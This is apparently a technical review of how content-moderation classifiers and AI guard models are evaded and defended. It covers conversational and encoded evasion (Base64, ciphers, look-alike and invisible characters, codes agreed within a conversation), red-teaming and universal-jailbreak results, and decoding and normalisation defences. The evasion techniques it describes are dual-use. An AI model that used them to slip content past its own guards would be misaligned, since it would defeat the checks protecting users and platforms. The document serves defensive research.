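# Defending content moderation against conversational and encoded evasion: context tracking, classifier ensembles and adversarial training

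## How automated moderation decides, and where evasion gets past it

Content moderation means checking what people post, send or request on an online service against its rules. Human readers alone cannot keep up with the volume. Twitter carried 375 million public tweets on 21 September 2022, the day that Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) audited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. Large services therefore leave much of the first reading to software. The main part of that software is a moderation classifier, a model that scores how likely a text is to break a stated policy. Engineers also call the classifier a guard model when it protects an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

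Many of these classifiers judge one message at a time, as written. People evade them by spreading their intent across several messages or by disguising the text. Defences exist against both methods, but each produces more wrong flags, needs more computation or takes more time.

### From text to action

A film forum forbids giving away endings. When a member writes "I liked it until the last ten minutes," the system passes the text to the classifier, which returns a score between 0 and 1, say 0.15. The forum has set a threshold of 0.8, and the system acts only on messages that score at or above it, so this message appears. Another member writes "The butler did it," which scores 0.96, so the system acts.

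Real systems run the same steps with more scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the company's free moderation model, which takes text or images and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and a score for each category of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier OpenAI classifier, built by replacing the last layer of a small GPT language model with eight small networks that each produce a score. Five of them cover sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three cover especially severe forms of these. The separate scores let a service be strict in one category and lenient in another.

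Each service decides what happens after a flag. Bluesky, a social network that publishes a log of its moderation decisions, attaches labels to posts, and each label by default hides the post, shows a warning first or only displays the label. OpenAI suggests that applications built on its models filter the content, send it to a reviewer or intervene with the account. The right threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and how common harmful content is. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of moderation models, found that the choice of classifier can also depend on these two factors.

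Bluesky's log also shows how unevenly machines and people divide the work. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 10.6 million labels from 2025 and used the delay between post and label as a rough sign of human involvement. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for the label "porn" and 8.4 days for the label "rude". Rudeness depends on tone and on who is talking to whom, and Bluesky evidently does not rely on a classifier alone to judge it.

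### Platforms and assistants

A platform can check a message before or after publishing it. Bluesky's labelling service takes posts from a public stream of all new posts, so it labels them only after they are published. Readers can report what the software missed.

An AI assistant is different because the service produces half of the conversation. The service can check the request before the model answers, and check the reply before the person finishes reading it. A disguised request may look like nonsense to the guard model, but if the assistant decodes it and answers in plain words, the second check can catch what the first missed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, requests that testers had broken into fragments often became detectable once the model began to respond.

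Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for the request and a separate one for the reply. Testers got past it by having the model disguise its reply as well, so that the reply looked harmless without the request. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which judges each reply together with its request.

### Two kinds of evasion

Conversational evasion means spreading a harmful purpose over several messages so each looks acceptable alone. On the film forum, a member might write "My favourite character is the butler," then an hour later add "Hardly anyone guesses the murderer," and then "My favourite fooled the whole cinema." No single message gives away the ending, but anyone who reads all three can tell that the butler is the murderer.

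Encoded evasion means changing the written form of a text so that a classifier misclassifies it but the intended reader, human or model, still understands it. For example, a forum member might write "The butler did it" backwards, as "ti did reltub ehT". A patient reader can reverse the letters, but such strings rarely appear in the ordinary English a classifier is trained on, so it may well give them a low score.

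Conversational evasion exploits the assumption that a message can be judged alone. That assumption is weak even without deliberate evasion. Singh and colleagues found that 96% of the Bluesky posts labelled "rude" and 79% of those labelled "threat" were replies, which take part of their meaning from the post above. Tonneau and colleagues traced some of the classifiers' false alarms on Twitter to tweets that quoted hateful language without endorsing it. Testing has long relied on the same assumption. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) note that developers have assessed existing defences for AI assistants on single prompts, although a harmful purpose can be spread across several harmless-looking turns.

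Encoded evasion exploits a different assumption, that the classifier and the recipient read the same thing. A person sees shapes on a screen, but a classifier receives character codes, and two texts that look identical can have completely different codes. When the recipient is an AI assistant, it is usually much larger than the guard model and can interpret text that the guard cannot. Filtering may have a theoretical limit, since a 2026 result by Fairoze and colleagues holds that no filter running materially faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case.

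Markov and colleagues reported in 2023 that their moderation classifier was "not strong at handling typographical errors", a weakness they had only partly fixed. One likely reason is that classifiers learn surface cues. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, found profanity in nearly 73% of the harmless messages that the filter wrongly flagged in one test collection. That collection is full of swearing, so the figure is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the auditors' hypothesis that the filter treats swear words as a sign of hate. Hostile messages that are politely worded or misspelled can easily get past such a filter.

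A guard model may let a harmful encoded prompt through for either of two reasons. It may fail to recover the content, or it may represent the content in its internal activations and still return "safe". More training on verdicts can help with the second failure but not the first. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish the two in two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful prompts in 19 encodings. When the text was interleaved with invisible characters, 8 of the 100 prompts on one guard and 7 on the other had recoverable content but received a "safe" verdict. The method gave no usable reading for real ciphers, so how often each failure occurs with them remains unknown.

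### Recall, false positives and precision

Four measures recur in this field. Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking.

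Precision behaves unlike the others because it depends on how common harmful content is. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and π for the share of harmful items. Out of N items, πN are harmful and the system flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless and the system flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags, N cancels:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

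If only 1 item in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate will be wrong in more than 99% of its flags. A million items would contain 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch 90 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 999,900 harmless items, which is 9,999. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags would be correct, a precision of about 0.9%.

The table varies one number at a time, starting from that example.

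| Recall | False positive rate | Harmful share | Correct flags per million | Wrong flags per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 1% | 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

When violating content is rare, cutting the false positive rate tenfold greatly improves precision, whereas perfect recall barely changes it. At Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune their labelling model to minimise false positives first, while keeping recall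 above a set minimum.

Shares this small are normal. In a sample of prompts to OpenAI's models, Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% and hateful threats in 0.017%. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity at 0.07% to 0.08% on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. Some of these figures are shares of items and others are shares of views, as Pinterest's are. The formula only works if r, f and π all use the same unit.

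AUROC hides the problem because it compares harmful and harmless items in pairs, regardless of how common each is. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) credits Saito and Rehmsmeier with showing this in 2015, though the underlying confusion has long been known as the base-rate fallacy. An example from image detection shows how misleading AUROC can be. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-generated images, an ensemble (several classifiers whose outputs feed one decision) had a false positive rate 9.4 times that of a single detector. If 1% of images were synthetic, the single detector's precision would be 57% and the ensemble's 13%.

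Classifier scores can still be useful for ranking posts for human review. Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold at which the hate speech classifiers they tested had both high precision and high recall, but about half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At the rate of 0.29%, a million tweets would contain 2,900 hateful ones, and the 32,000 with the highest scores would include about 1,450 of them. Deleting all 32,000 would be indefensible because more than 95% are not hateful, but having people review them in order of score is a reasonable use of their time.

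Published error rates depend on what the mistakes are divided by. Meta reports that at the end of the first half of 2026 its enforcement precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also says that the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of all content in one quarter of 2025. Both figures can be true because the first divides mistakes by removals, while the second divides them by hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which no one would have considered removing.

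Neither figure shows how much harmful content stayed up. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of content on which the company has already acted, so the samples cannot include harmful content it missed. Estimating recall requires labelling a random sample of all content. Singh and colleagues did this for Bluesky, using 1,000 posts that the moderation service had labelled and 1,000 random ones. Precision was 0.837 and recall was 0.222. In the random posts, they found 4.5 times as much harmful content as the service had. The recall figure is less reliable than the precision figure, because they annotated the posts themselves and harmful posts are a minority of any random sample, but the error would have to be large for the true recall to be satisfactory.

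### Computation, delay and human review

Wrong flags are one price of a defence. The others are added computation, delay and human review.

Developers usually report computation as overhead, the extra processing as a share of what the assistant itself uses. Anthropic's first published classifiers added about 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who say that the extra processing and refusals limited how widely the company could deploy them. Their newer system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a trial run. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites an Anthropic estimate that the overhead has fallen to roughly 1%. Because nobody has labelled the traffic, the refusal and flag rates include both correct and wrong decisions. They therefore give only an upper limit on wrong refusals, which is 3,800 per million for the first system and 500 per million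 for the newer one.

Classifiers that reason through a written policy before they answer use far more computation than those that don't. Safety reasoning used up to 16% of total computation in some launches, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*.

On a platform, delay is the time a harmful post stays visible, which ranges from seconds to days on Bluesky, while with an assistant it is the time a person waits for a reply. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* describes two ways to keep that wait short. Small, fast classifiers select what the slow model examines, and in some cases the slow model runs while the reply is already being sent and can intervene afterwards. With the second method, the person may briefly see something the system later withdraws.

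Human review is often the scarcest resource. If a reviewer needs one minute per flag, the 10,089 flags in the worked example take 168 hours to review, and 90 of them are justified. Tonneau and colleagues simulated human review for Twitter, with moderators taking the highest-ranked tweets first. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, review would have prevented 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, assuming an hourly wage of $20 adjusted for purchasing power. The simulation assumed slower review than platforms probably use, so the true cost may be lower.

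### Fixed tests and tests by people who adapt

All these measures need test data, which usually comes from a fixed set of texts collected and labelled before the test. A fixed set is easy to reuse and lets researchers compare systems. The results are averages over texts written mostly by people who had never encountered the classifier being tested.

Someone trying to evade a classifier will try another wording when the first fails, and can learn from each refusal. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 90% and each new wording has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 65% after ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and 88% after twenty. Real attempts are not independent, so a tester will do better than this if they learn from each failure, and worse if their ideas all share a flaw. Average recall on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to whether a persistent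 person will get through.

An adaptive test pits such people, or programs acting as them, against the finished defence. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) notes that defences that looked robust on a fixed test set have repeatedly failed once testers could adapt to the deployed configuration. Its own experiments therefore use only testers who know which defence they face, with one stated exception.

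*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) measures how adaptive attacks affect defences against a related problem, prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that an assistant will process. Several defences that let few attacks through on 420 fixed cases let through as much as 50% when the attacks adapted to them. The adaptive test used 40 cases selected as vulnerable, and the protected model was small, so part of the difference comes from the choice of cases.

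Anthropic tests on a larger scale, paying people for red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets an AI assistant to answer most or all of a set of forbidden questions, in this case eight. Cunningham and colleagues report that red-teamers sent 695,000 queries to the earlier system and found 13 serious weaknesses. That is 0.002% of queries, a failure rate that would round to zero on a fixed test set. Yet four of the 13 got the model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. These four took an average of 27 hours of work, by the testers' own count.

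More than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against the newest version produced no strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions. This is much stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but it covers only what those testers tried in that time. Testers in the paid programme had also found no universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from an intermediate version, but experts outside the programme then found some, with considerable effort and automated tools.

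Fixed test sets also become outdated. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), an account of a guard model in commercial use, describes threats so new that no public benchmark covered them, and the team had to build its test sets from live traffic. Red-teaming can expose simpler faults too. Before releasing their classifier, Markov et al. asked colleagues to look for weaknesses beyond the test data, and found that the presence of a "#" raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful examples in the training data were short tweets.

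## Recognising and decoding disguised text

Encoded text can get past a guard model because the model cannot decode it, or because the model decodes it and still returns "safe". Training on verdicts can correct only the second failure, because a better decision rule doesn't help if the model can't decode the text. To fix the first, a separate decoder has to recover the text before the guard model classifies it.

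### What a guard model recovers from encoded text

Zhang and colleagues looked for the content with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. As a model processes text, each layer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

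Fitting sets the weights w and the constant b so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low. A probe this simple can compute little itself, so if it separates the two groups, the activations must already contain information that distinguishes them.

The team fitted the probe on plain text, using 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They then applied it to the same prompts in 19 encodings: twelve ciphers, two changes of order and five changes to the characters' appearance. They did not refit it on encoded prompts, because it could then have learned any surface difference between the harmful and harmless prompts. They tried 32 layers and two positions in the prompt, kept the best of the 64 combinations, and recorded the guard's classification in the same pass.

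Most of the apparent findings then disappeared as the team added controls. The table gives the number of encodings, out of 19, on which the probe still seemed to find content.

| Control, each added to those above it | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary significance test | 17 | 12 |
| Compare only prompts of similar length | 6 | 7 |
| Require a score clearly above that on undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
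| Test the probe on prompts it was not fitted on | 3 | 4 |

The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and this difference remains after encoding. Ranking prompts by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.654, so a probe could appear to work without recovering any of the words.

For the next control, the team asked the general language models on which the guards are based to write out the encoded prompts. One model could not decode any prompts in 12 of the 19 encodings, and the other could not decode any in 14. A probe that seems to find content in those encodings is presumably detecting something else. This control removed the largest result of the first analysis, in which Llama Guard 3 had seemed to recover 77 prompts in 100 from a letter-shift cipher and let them all pass.

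The last control in the table checks for memorisation. A probe fitted on a plain-text prompt may classify the encoded version correctly only because it is the same prompt, so the team fitted the probe on half the prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, over 200 random splits. The best AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

A separate check on the verdicts removed one more result from WildGuard. This left each guard with results for look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed word order. The team had included reversed word order only as a comparison because it leaves every word intact. With look-alike letters, the rate of prompts recovered but passed could have been zero. With invisible characters, the rate averaged 8 in 100 on Llama Guard 3, ranging from 2 to 16 across the splits, and 7 in 100 on WildGuard, ranging from 2 to 14. Without the memory control, the figures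 would have been 17 and 23.

These numbers are small, but Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard missed only 17 and 29 of the 100 prompts in this encoding, so the probe could find the content in about half of Llama Guard 3's misses and a quarter of WildGuard's. The team treats both rates as minimums. The experiment shows that the content was present, but not that the guards could have used it. The team has not yet tested that, which would mean removing the relevant direction from the activations and seeing whether the verdict changes.

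The experiment produced no measurement for the ciphers because the probe's readings on them were never clearly above its level on undecodable text. The guards may still have recovered some content, since a linear probe at one layer and position can miss content that a model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over several tokens. A guard probably cannot decode a cipher that its parent model cannot decode, but this is an assumption that the experiment did not test.

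The gap matters less to a defender than it might seem, because decoding a cipher gives the guard plain text, which it handles well regardless of how much it could recover from the encoded version. The one confirmed case of the second failure is also easy to fix without training, because software can delete invisible characters before the text reaches the guard.

### Recognising an encoding by its tokens

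The easiest way to check for encoded text is to look at the output of the tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, until common words have become single tokens. Encoded text is rare in that material, so the tokeniser splits it into short tokens.

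*Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter that divides the number of characters in a text by the number of tokens. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, one English passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. Shifting every letter three places in the alphabet raises the count to 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The filter marks a text as encoded when this average falls below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o.

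The test used about 20,000 English prompts, each in its original form and in five disguises: Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), shifted letters, reversed text, binary digits, and numbers in place of letters.

| Tokeniser | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy, all disguises | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.8% |
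| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 1.2% |

The last column is an inference. When Zychlinski and Kainan compared the original prompts with one disguise at a time, four of the five disguises gave exactly the same accuracy for a given tokeniser, for example 99.6% with GPT-4o. Those four comparisons share only the original prompts, so the errors are probably original prompts that the filter wrongly flagged. The original prompts make up half of each comparison, so an error rate of 0.4% implies a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

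That false-positive rate is good for a test that takes so little compute, but too high for blocking. If one prompt in 1,000 were encoded and the filter caught them all, only about 11% of the prompts it flagged would be encoded, and many of those would be harmless. The filter is more useful for deciding which texts to send to a decoder. The reported accuracy may also be slightly too high, because it was measured on the same collection used to choose the thresholds.

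The method works on texts as short as about three tokens. For a message that is only partly encoded, Zychlinski and Kainan slide a five-token window along the text and measure each window separately. They illustrate this with one example and give no error rates. Longer messages contain more windows, and so more chances of a wrong flag. If each window had an independent 0.8% chance of a wrong flag, a harmless message of 500 tokens would have a 98% chance of at least one. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring windows overlap, but a window filter still needs a stricter threshold than a filter for whole messages.

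A more basic problem is that the filter misclassifies ordinary Chinese and Arabic text as encoded English, because both have few characters per token. The proposed remedy adds a second tokeniser, from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model trained mostly on English. This tokeniser splits a Chinese character into meaningless fragments, each of which prints as at least one character. The filter adds up the printed lengths of all the tokens and divides the total by the length of the text. The ratio is 1 for English, plain or disguised, and at least 2 for a three-character Chinese greeting that GPT-2 splits into six tokens.

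The filter can then apply its threshold only where the ratio is 1. This avoids wrongly flagging ordinary Chinese and Arabic text, but it also leaves disguised text in those languages unchecked. Zychlinski and Kainan justify the omission by saying they lack concrete evidence that such attacks work. A ratio above 1 also does not prove that a text is in another language, because GPT-2 splits most emoji into fragments too.

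The older alternative is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token after seeing those before it. Ordinary sentences score low and gibberish high. Computing this takes a full pass through a language model, whereas an AI assistant has to tokenise every prompt anyway. Zychlinski and Kainan compared the two measures using three small models and found that the perplexities of original and disguised prompts overlapped, while characters per token separated them. They show this in plots without error rates. Part of the reason may be that some encodings are easy to predict: in a string of binary digits, the next character is nearly always a 0 or a 1.

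*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used a perplexity filter as a baseline for its own decoding system. The filter caught only 28.67% of harmful prompts disguised in ten ways, partly because seven of the ten wrap the request in fluent English or program code, which a perplexity filter is not meant to catch. The choice of disguises does less to explain the filter's false positives. The paper combines recall r and the false positive rate f in a single score, √(r(1 − f)). The filter scored 45.83%, which implies that it wrongly flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless prompts, although the researchers had set its threshold to keep that share near 1% on other text. A perplexity threshold set for one kind of prompt evidently does not work well for another.

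### Normalising characters

Normalisation replaces different written forms of a character with one standard form. This is needed because Unicode, the standard that assigns a numeric code to every character, often has several codes for what looks like the same letter. Zhang and colleagues' block rates show how much these differences affect a guard.

| Form of the harmful prompts | Llama Guard 3 blocks, per 100 | WildGuard blocks, per 100 | What undoes it |
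|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 | 99 | Nothing needed |
| Look-alike letters | 92 | 75 | Table of look-alikes |
| Full-width letters | 85 | 0 | Compatibility form |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 | 71 | Deletion |
| Added accents and marks | 79 | 25 | Deletion of the marks |
| Invisible copies of letters | 0 | 0 | Conversion to letters |
| Reversed letters | 0 | 0 | Decoding |
| Twelve ciphers | 0 to 2 | 0 | Decoding |

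Full-width letters exist so that Latin text can line up with Chinese and Japanese characters. Unicode lists them, along with circled letters, joined letters and superscripts, as compatibility forms of ordinary characters, and standard software converts them to those characters in one step. That would turn the full-width prompts back into the plain-text versions, 99% of which WildGuard blocks. The conversion loses some information, such as the superscript when "mc²" becomes "mc2". This hardly matters to a moderation classifier, but it would introduce errors if the forum displayed the converted text.

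Look-alike letters need a separate table because compatibility conversion doesn't change them. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", for example, are different letters in Unicode. Software can replace each group of look-alikes with one letter, but doing this throughout a Russian message would leave a jumble of two alphabets. A safer rule converts only words that mix alphabets, though some product names and mathematical expressions mix them legitimately.

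Invisible characters also have legitimate uses. Persian spelling uses one inside words to control how letters join, and a family emoji is often several emoji joined by another invisible character. If a system deletes these characters from a message, it damages Persian text and splits the family into separate people. It should therefore normalise a copy for the classifier and leave the displayed message unchanged.

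If a guard checks a separate copy of the text sent to an AI assistant, it can miss a hidden message that the assistant receives. Unicode has a set of invisible characters that match ordinary letters one for one, and the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales use them. A message written in these characters would still reach the assistant if they were removed only from the guard's copy. The guard has to receive everything the assistant does, so the system can either convert the characters to visible letters for the guard or delete them from the assistant's text as well.

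### Decoding until nothing changes

Ciphers and encodings such as Base64 change more than the appearance of letters, so the system has to reverse them. Because people can apply several in succession, the system usually tries each known decoder, keeps any result that makes sense, and repeats the process until a full round changes nothing.

A member of the film forum could disguise "The butler did it" by reversing the phrase, encoding it in Base64, typing it in full-width letters and putting an invisible character in the middle.

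| Step | Text after the step |
|---|---|
| Message arrives | ｄＧｋｇＺＧｌｋＩＨＪｌｂＨＲ１ＹｉＢｌａＦＱ＝ |
| Convert full-width letters, delete the invisible character | dGkgZGlkIHJlbHR1YiBlaFQ= |
| Decode Base64 | ti did reltub ehT |
| Reverse the letters | The butler did it |
| Try every decoder again | No further change |

The system then classifies both the original and the decoded text, and acts on the higher score. The forum's classifier gives the plain phrase 0.96, so even if it gives the original message only 0.05, the higher score exceeds the threshold of 0.8 and the system acts.

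Normalisation comes first here because GPT-2's tokeniser would otherwise break the full-width letters into fragments, and the filter for encoded English would misclassify the message as another language and skip it. Normalising takes so little computation that a system can do it to every message before counting tokens.

Each decoder also needs a rule for when to accept its output. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast guard model that decodes Base64 before classifying. Its published detection rule matches any four consecutive characters from the Base64 alphabet. That alphabet includes every unaccented letter, so the rule matches the word "film", which decodes to "~)f". The software may be stricter than the published rule, but the example shows why a decoder should keep a result only if it looks more like language than the original text.

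A system that decodes text repeatedly can avoid an endless loop by accepting a reversal only when it raises the number of characters per token. Without this rule, it could keep switching between a phrase and its reverse. Repeated Base64 decoding must end anyway, because each round turns every four characters into three bytes and so shortens the text. At GPT-4o's threshold of 2.92 characters per token, a 17-character phrase counts as encoded if it needs six or more tokens. "The butler did it" has 17 characters but consists of four common words, so it should need only four or five tokens and not count as encoded. Limiting the number of decoding rounds is still sensible, since someone can stack many layers of encoding to waste computation.

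Classifying the original message as well as the decoded version protects against bad decoding. Otherwise, a decoder that wrongly "corrects" a plain harmful message would hide it from the classifier. Checking both versions gives the classifier a second chance to wrongly flag a harmless message, but only if decoding changes the message. If decoding changes 1% of harmless messages and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the decoded versions, the overall false positive rate rises by at most 0.01 percentage points.

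### Restoring words that have no fixed code

No fixed rule can reliably recover the original word from a misspelling. A member who writes "b*tler" probably means "butler" but could also mean "battler", and only the rest of the sentence can show which. Misspellings matter most on platforms, where the recipients are people who can guess the intended word at a glance but are unlikely to decode Base64 unaided.

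Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020) made an early attempt to train a model to make this kind of guess in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*. They scrambled letters, substituted look-alike characters and introduced misspellings in a large collection of text, then trained a model to recover the original words from the altered ones and the surrounding words. The surrounding words matter because "duck", in their example, may be a bird or a disguised swear word. Developers using this method need to anticipate the kinds of alteration, but they do not need a list of the words that people will disguise.

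The gain was modest. On Wikipedia comments with altered words, a classifier built on the restoration model had a recall of 64%, against 61% for one built on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. On unaltered comments, their recall was 89% and 91% respectively. When the researchers also appended harmless filler words, both had a recall of about 60%. Human raters did not find the altered comments significantly less toxic, so the classifiers were missing toxicity that people still recognised.

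*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) had more success with Chinese, where a writer can replace a character with one that looks or sounds similar. It translates disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese, using a model trained on two million sentence pairs for each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography. For example, in a warning to stay away from gambling, the model restores two look-alike characters to the word for gambling. The classifier then receives each character's meaning, shape and pronunciation, which helps when the translation leaves an error.

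The test used 4,000 disguised posts from real social media, half abusive and half pornographic. On abusive posts with one altered word, an undefended classifier had a recall of 48.8%. Translation raised recall to 85.7%, and the full system reached 92.3%. On ordinary test data, the full system's accuracy was within two percentage points of the undefended classifier's.

Off-the-shelf spelling correctors hardly helped. The best of them reached 49.8% on the same abusive posts, and one lowered accuracy on ordinary text from 88% to 84%, partly because it replaced correctly spelled toxic words as if they were misspellings. Restoration models evidently need training on deliberate disguises, since accidental mistakes look different. Li and colleagues report that the system also held up against attacks that adapted to it, reducing the success rate against abuse detection by 74.5%. All these results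 predate today's large language models, which can often infer a misspelled word without a separate restoration step.

### What decoding adds to a modern guard

*DecipherGuard* puts fixed decoders in front of Llama Guard 3. The system first tries to decode the input as Base64. If that fails, a language detector checks for Zulu, which guards trained mainly on English handle poorly, and Google's translation service translates any Zulu into English. Otherwise the system tries each possible letter shift and keeps the result the detector recognises as English. Yang and colleagues also trained a small add-on to the guard, with about 0.05% as many parameters, on 940 disguised harmful prompts. They tested the decoders and the add-on separately.

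| Version | Recall on disguised prompts | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 57.65% | 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.23% | 0.1% |
| With training | 92.31% | 0.9% |
| With both | 94.05% | 1.1% |

The right-hand column is again calculated from the team's combined score, assuming that score uses the recall shown here. The paper's introduction gives 92.09% for the full system, with no explanation for the difference.

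Llama Guard 3 blocked 81.64% of harmful prompts in plain text, but only 2.55% of the same prompts in Base64, 4.84% in letter shifts and 32.73% in Zulu. Raising all three to the plain-text rate would add about 20.5 percentage points to the average over ten disguises. Decoding alone added 18.6 points, most of the possible gain, without a measurable rise in false positives.

Training has the better results in the table, but the test is biased in its favour. All the training examples that the team describes were labelled "unsafe", and the 2,000 harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions in plain English. A guard could therefore do well by learning that encoded text is always unsafe. The results suggest this may have happened, because the full system blocked 98.74% of the Base64 prompts, while the original guard blocks only 81.64% when given the plain words. The test doesn't show whether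 the full system would also block a harmless recipe in Base64. Training on encoded text needs to include harmless examples as well as unsafe ones.

The team says the full system reduces false alarms, which is true compared with the perplexity filter but apparently not compared with Llama Guard 3. Their scores imply that wrong flags rose from two or three of the 2,000 harmless prompts to about 22 with the full system. If one prompt in 10,000 were harmful and disguised, about 7% of the flags from the version with decoding would be correct, compared with under 1% for the full system, despite its higher recall.

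### Wrong flags and delay

Much harmless text looks encoded. Programmers paste Base64 into questions about their code, web pages store small images in it, and passwords, product codes and DNA sequences break into short tokens. Neither *Broken-Token* nor *DecipherGuard* reports how often its filter wrongly flags such text.

How the system handles encoded content matters more than how often it recognises it. Blocking everything that looks encoded would also block people who send encoded content for harmless reasons. If the system decodes the content first, it discards images because they decode to unreadable bytes, and the classifier passes an encoded recipe because it can read the recipe. The remaining wrong flags come from decoders that find words where there are none and from the classifier's ordinary mistakes on decoded text.

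Normalisation may also reduce wrong flags. Llama Guard 3 wrongly blocked 23 of Zhang and colleagues' 100 harmless prompts in plain text, a high figure because the prompts were designed to resemble harmful ones. It blocked between 29 and 42 when the same prompts contained look-alike letters, invisible characters, added marks or reversed word order. WildGuard blocked 45 in plain text but only between 5 and 29 with these disguises. Neither guard appears to flag text merely for being encoded, since the guards rarely blocked prompts without recoverable content wherever the probe gave a usable reading. But the disguise changes the verdict on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, and removing it at least returns the guard to the error rate its operator measured on plain text.

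Fixed decoders add little delay. *DecipherGuard* takes 370.7 milliseconds per prompt, including 37.7 for decoding. Letter shifts take up nearly all of the decoding time, because the system may run its language detector on up to 26 versions of the text. Base64 takes 0.2 milliseconds. The 0.5 milliseconds reported for Zulu almost certainly leaves out the call to the translation service, because it is a median over all prompts and more than nine in ten were not in Zulu. Ahmed and colleagues put the network delay of outside moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds, and a translation service probably adds a similar delay. Using one also sends users' prompts to another company. Ahmed and colleagues' own guard runs entirely locally, and its preprocessing adds less than 0.1 milliseconds to a total of 37.6.

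Classifying the decoded text requires a second pass through the guard model, which takes about a third of a second for a model the size of Llama Guard 3. Only messages that decoding has changed need this pass, and a service with spare capacity can run it at the same time as the pass on the original text.

### Codes agreed inside a conversation

A fixed decoder can undo only the encodings its makers included. But two people, or a person and an AI assistant, can invent a new one as they talk. On the film forum, a member might write, "From now on, 'teapot' means the murderer," and an hour later, "The butler is the teapot."

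None of the defences so far has anything to act on in the second message. It has a normal number of characters per token. Its words are ordinary, correctly spelled English, so normalisation and restoration do not change it. A perplexity filter might score the sentence as slightly unusual, but people on a film forum often write unusual sentences. If the members had invented a new alphabet instead, the short tokens would show that the text was encoded, though no decoder would have the table needed to read it.

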